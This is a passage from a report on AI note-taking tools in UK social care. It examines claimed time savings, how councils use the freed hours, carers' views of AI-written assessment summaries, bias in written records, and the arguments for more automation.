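Dumfries and Galloway's pilot figure of up to nine hours saved a week came from its adult support and protection team, which Morgan chose partly because it had many vacancies. Even if all 300 regular users saved nine hours a week, the average across the 1,100 people the council trained would be about two and a half. People who keep using a tool are also likely to be those who gain most from it, so the council shouldn't expect the other 800 to save nine hours each.

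Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* describes a pilot with 20 staff, in which practitioners reported saving around 11 hours a week. An article by Kingston Council and the tool's supplier, Beam, in Coram's *From Insight to Impact 2025* (2025) puts the saving at four hours or more. These figures depend partly on how carefully staff check the drafts, so they are a poor guide to which council uses the tool best.

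Official totals for time saved can be based on even weaker evidence. Probation officers in England and Wales have used a similar tool, Justice Transcribe, in more than 1.2 million meetings. The *Justice Transcribe report* (2026) uses a "broad operational assumption" of 10 minutes saved per meeting. That comes to 200,000 hours, but nobody has measured the time actually saved.

There is more agreement that the tools change how meetings feel for staff. A senior social worker in Kingston said that Magic Notes let her keep eye contact and listen properly. Morgan's staff and the social workers Bruff interviewed also felt more present. One of them used the time she saved to ask children on WhatsApp how school had gone, beyond the contact the law required. These accounts of a real benefit are believable, but most come from people who chose to use the tools, and the supplier helped write the article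 that quoted the Kingston social worker. A medical trial that Meers and colleagues cite found that an AI scribe cut documentation time but didn't change how much time doctors spent with patients.

### More contact or more cases

Social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with people, according to Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute. In a 37-hour week, that is about seven and a half hours. A social worker with 16 families would spend an average of 28 minutes a week with each.

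If a tool saved her four hours and she spent all of them with families, each would get about 43 minutes. If her council filled those hours with more work, she could take on roughly two more families, but each would still get 28 minutes, so her relationships with the original 16 would not benefit.

Most social workers in the institute's study said they could still decide how to use the time they saved. One team leader thought targets or higher caseloads could change this. Eichler reported that the council in Worcestershire expects an AI tool to free 20% to 30% of social workers' time and is consulting on cutting 22 full-time posts. The union Unison called those posts "critical to safeguarding". The council's deputy leader said AI was a way of transforming services, not removing staff. But the council faces a £98 million budget gap, and if social workers take over some of the tasks of the lost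 posts, they will spend part of the freed time on them.

Using the saved time to take on more cases isn't necessarily bad, because people on a waiting list have no relationship with a social worker. Inspectors found there had been significant waits in Swindon for several kinds of assessment, according to a contract notice on Stotles, a website that lists public contracts. They also praised the council's "encouraging inroads" into its backlogs, according to Swindon Borough Council's *Swindon’s adult social care services well placed to deliver improvements*. If the hours Swindon saved went towards seeing people sooner, that may have done more good than longer visits to people who already had a social worker. In that case, the council should describe the benefit as shorter waits.

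Research in Practice warned that less administration won't necessarily mean more direct work, because rising demand may absorb the time. It recommended that the Department for Education commission a detailed evaluation of this question. Retention would be worth including in that evaluation, because some of Bruff's interviewees were working normal hours for the first time in years. If that persuades a social worker to stay in her job, the families she works with won't have to start again with someone new.

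### What carers thought of AI note-taking

In the experiment by Meers and colleagues, carers read about a social worker's visit to a person called Alex, who became tearful. The researchers analysed 1,102 answers after removing people who failed an attention check. The table gives net agreement, the percentage who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement about the assessment | Social worker's own notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
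|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| Dealt with Alex as an individual | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| Respected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |

Carers rated the checked summary slightly higher on information than the version without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. They rated it lower on privacy and on treating Alex as a person, and both of these differences were statistically significant. The last result is surprising because in the version without AI the social worker typed on a laptop throughout the conversation, which supporters of the tools say makes a visit impersonal. In every version, she gave Alex time to recover before continuing with her questions.

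The participants read a short description, so they couldn't experience the eye contact that the Kingston social worker valued. Someone who had both kinds of visit might prefer the one with the tool. The sample came from an online panel, and only 10% had been through a needs assessment themselves, although about half cared for someone who had.

In written comments, most people accepted the tools on condition that there was a human check and clear consent. Even enthusiasts wanted a person to review the notes. Many thought the person being assessed should be able to see and correct the summary. A smaller group objected to AI in social care specifically, often because they thought software couldn't pick up tone or emotion.

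People who learned more about Magic Notes in discussion groups seem to have been more positive about it. In Social Enterprise UK's *Member updates*, an executive at Beam, which supplies the tool, says that 86% of the people consulted by the innovation charity Nesta thought it would benefit social care as a whole. That figure is compatible with the carers' worries, since a person can believe that a tool will help an overstretched service and still feel less like a person when someone uses it on them.

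### The case for more automation

Human notes are a fairly low standard for AI notes to meet. Morgan said his own were very detailed when he first qualified but got shorter as he gained experience and had less time. An AI tool can quote exactly what a child said, which few people can do from memory. Parker accepts that AI notes, used responsibly, may be as good as or better than those of a stretched social worker.

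People also write biased records. Sun and colleagues (2022) examined more than 40,000 notes from a Chicago medical centre and found that, after adjusting for other differences, Black patients had about two and a half times the odds of having a negative description in their notes, such as "resistant" or "noncompliant". A language model can reproduce this kind of language. One social worker told Bruff that the way her tool referred to children was "horrific". But a supplier that finds a bad phrase can change the tool for every user at once, whereas a council has to persuade each member of staff to stop using the phrase.

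The tools help some staff do the job on more equal terms. A dyslexic worker in Swindon said that Magic Notes "helps my thoughts not get stuck". Writing seems to have got in the way of this worker's thinking, so the argument that writing helps social workers reflect doesn't hold for everyone. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*, on research that Beam commissioned, also mentions praise from a neurodivergent practitioner and a non-native English speaker. UK employers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled staff, and a council that banned these tools altogether could be removing a useful adjustment.

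People receiving care may also want less human contact in some parts of their lives. A woman who sleeps lightly may prefer a sensor to someone opening her door at two in the morning. A man might choose a toilet that washes and dries him over help from even the kindest carer, because he would rather do this alone. Tronto's last stage of care requires someone to find out how he responds instead of assuming that human help is always better.

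One defence of machines Pugh heard in her research is that they are better than nothing. This is persuasive for someone who would otherwise wait months for help. But governments and councils partly decide how much help there is, so they can make a machine look better by funding fewer people to help. Pugh worries that mainly the rich will be able to afford attention from another person. A council could watch for this by recording who gets a sensor or a chatbot instead of a visit, and whether anyone offered them the visit first.
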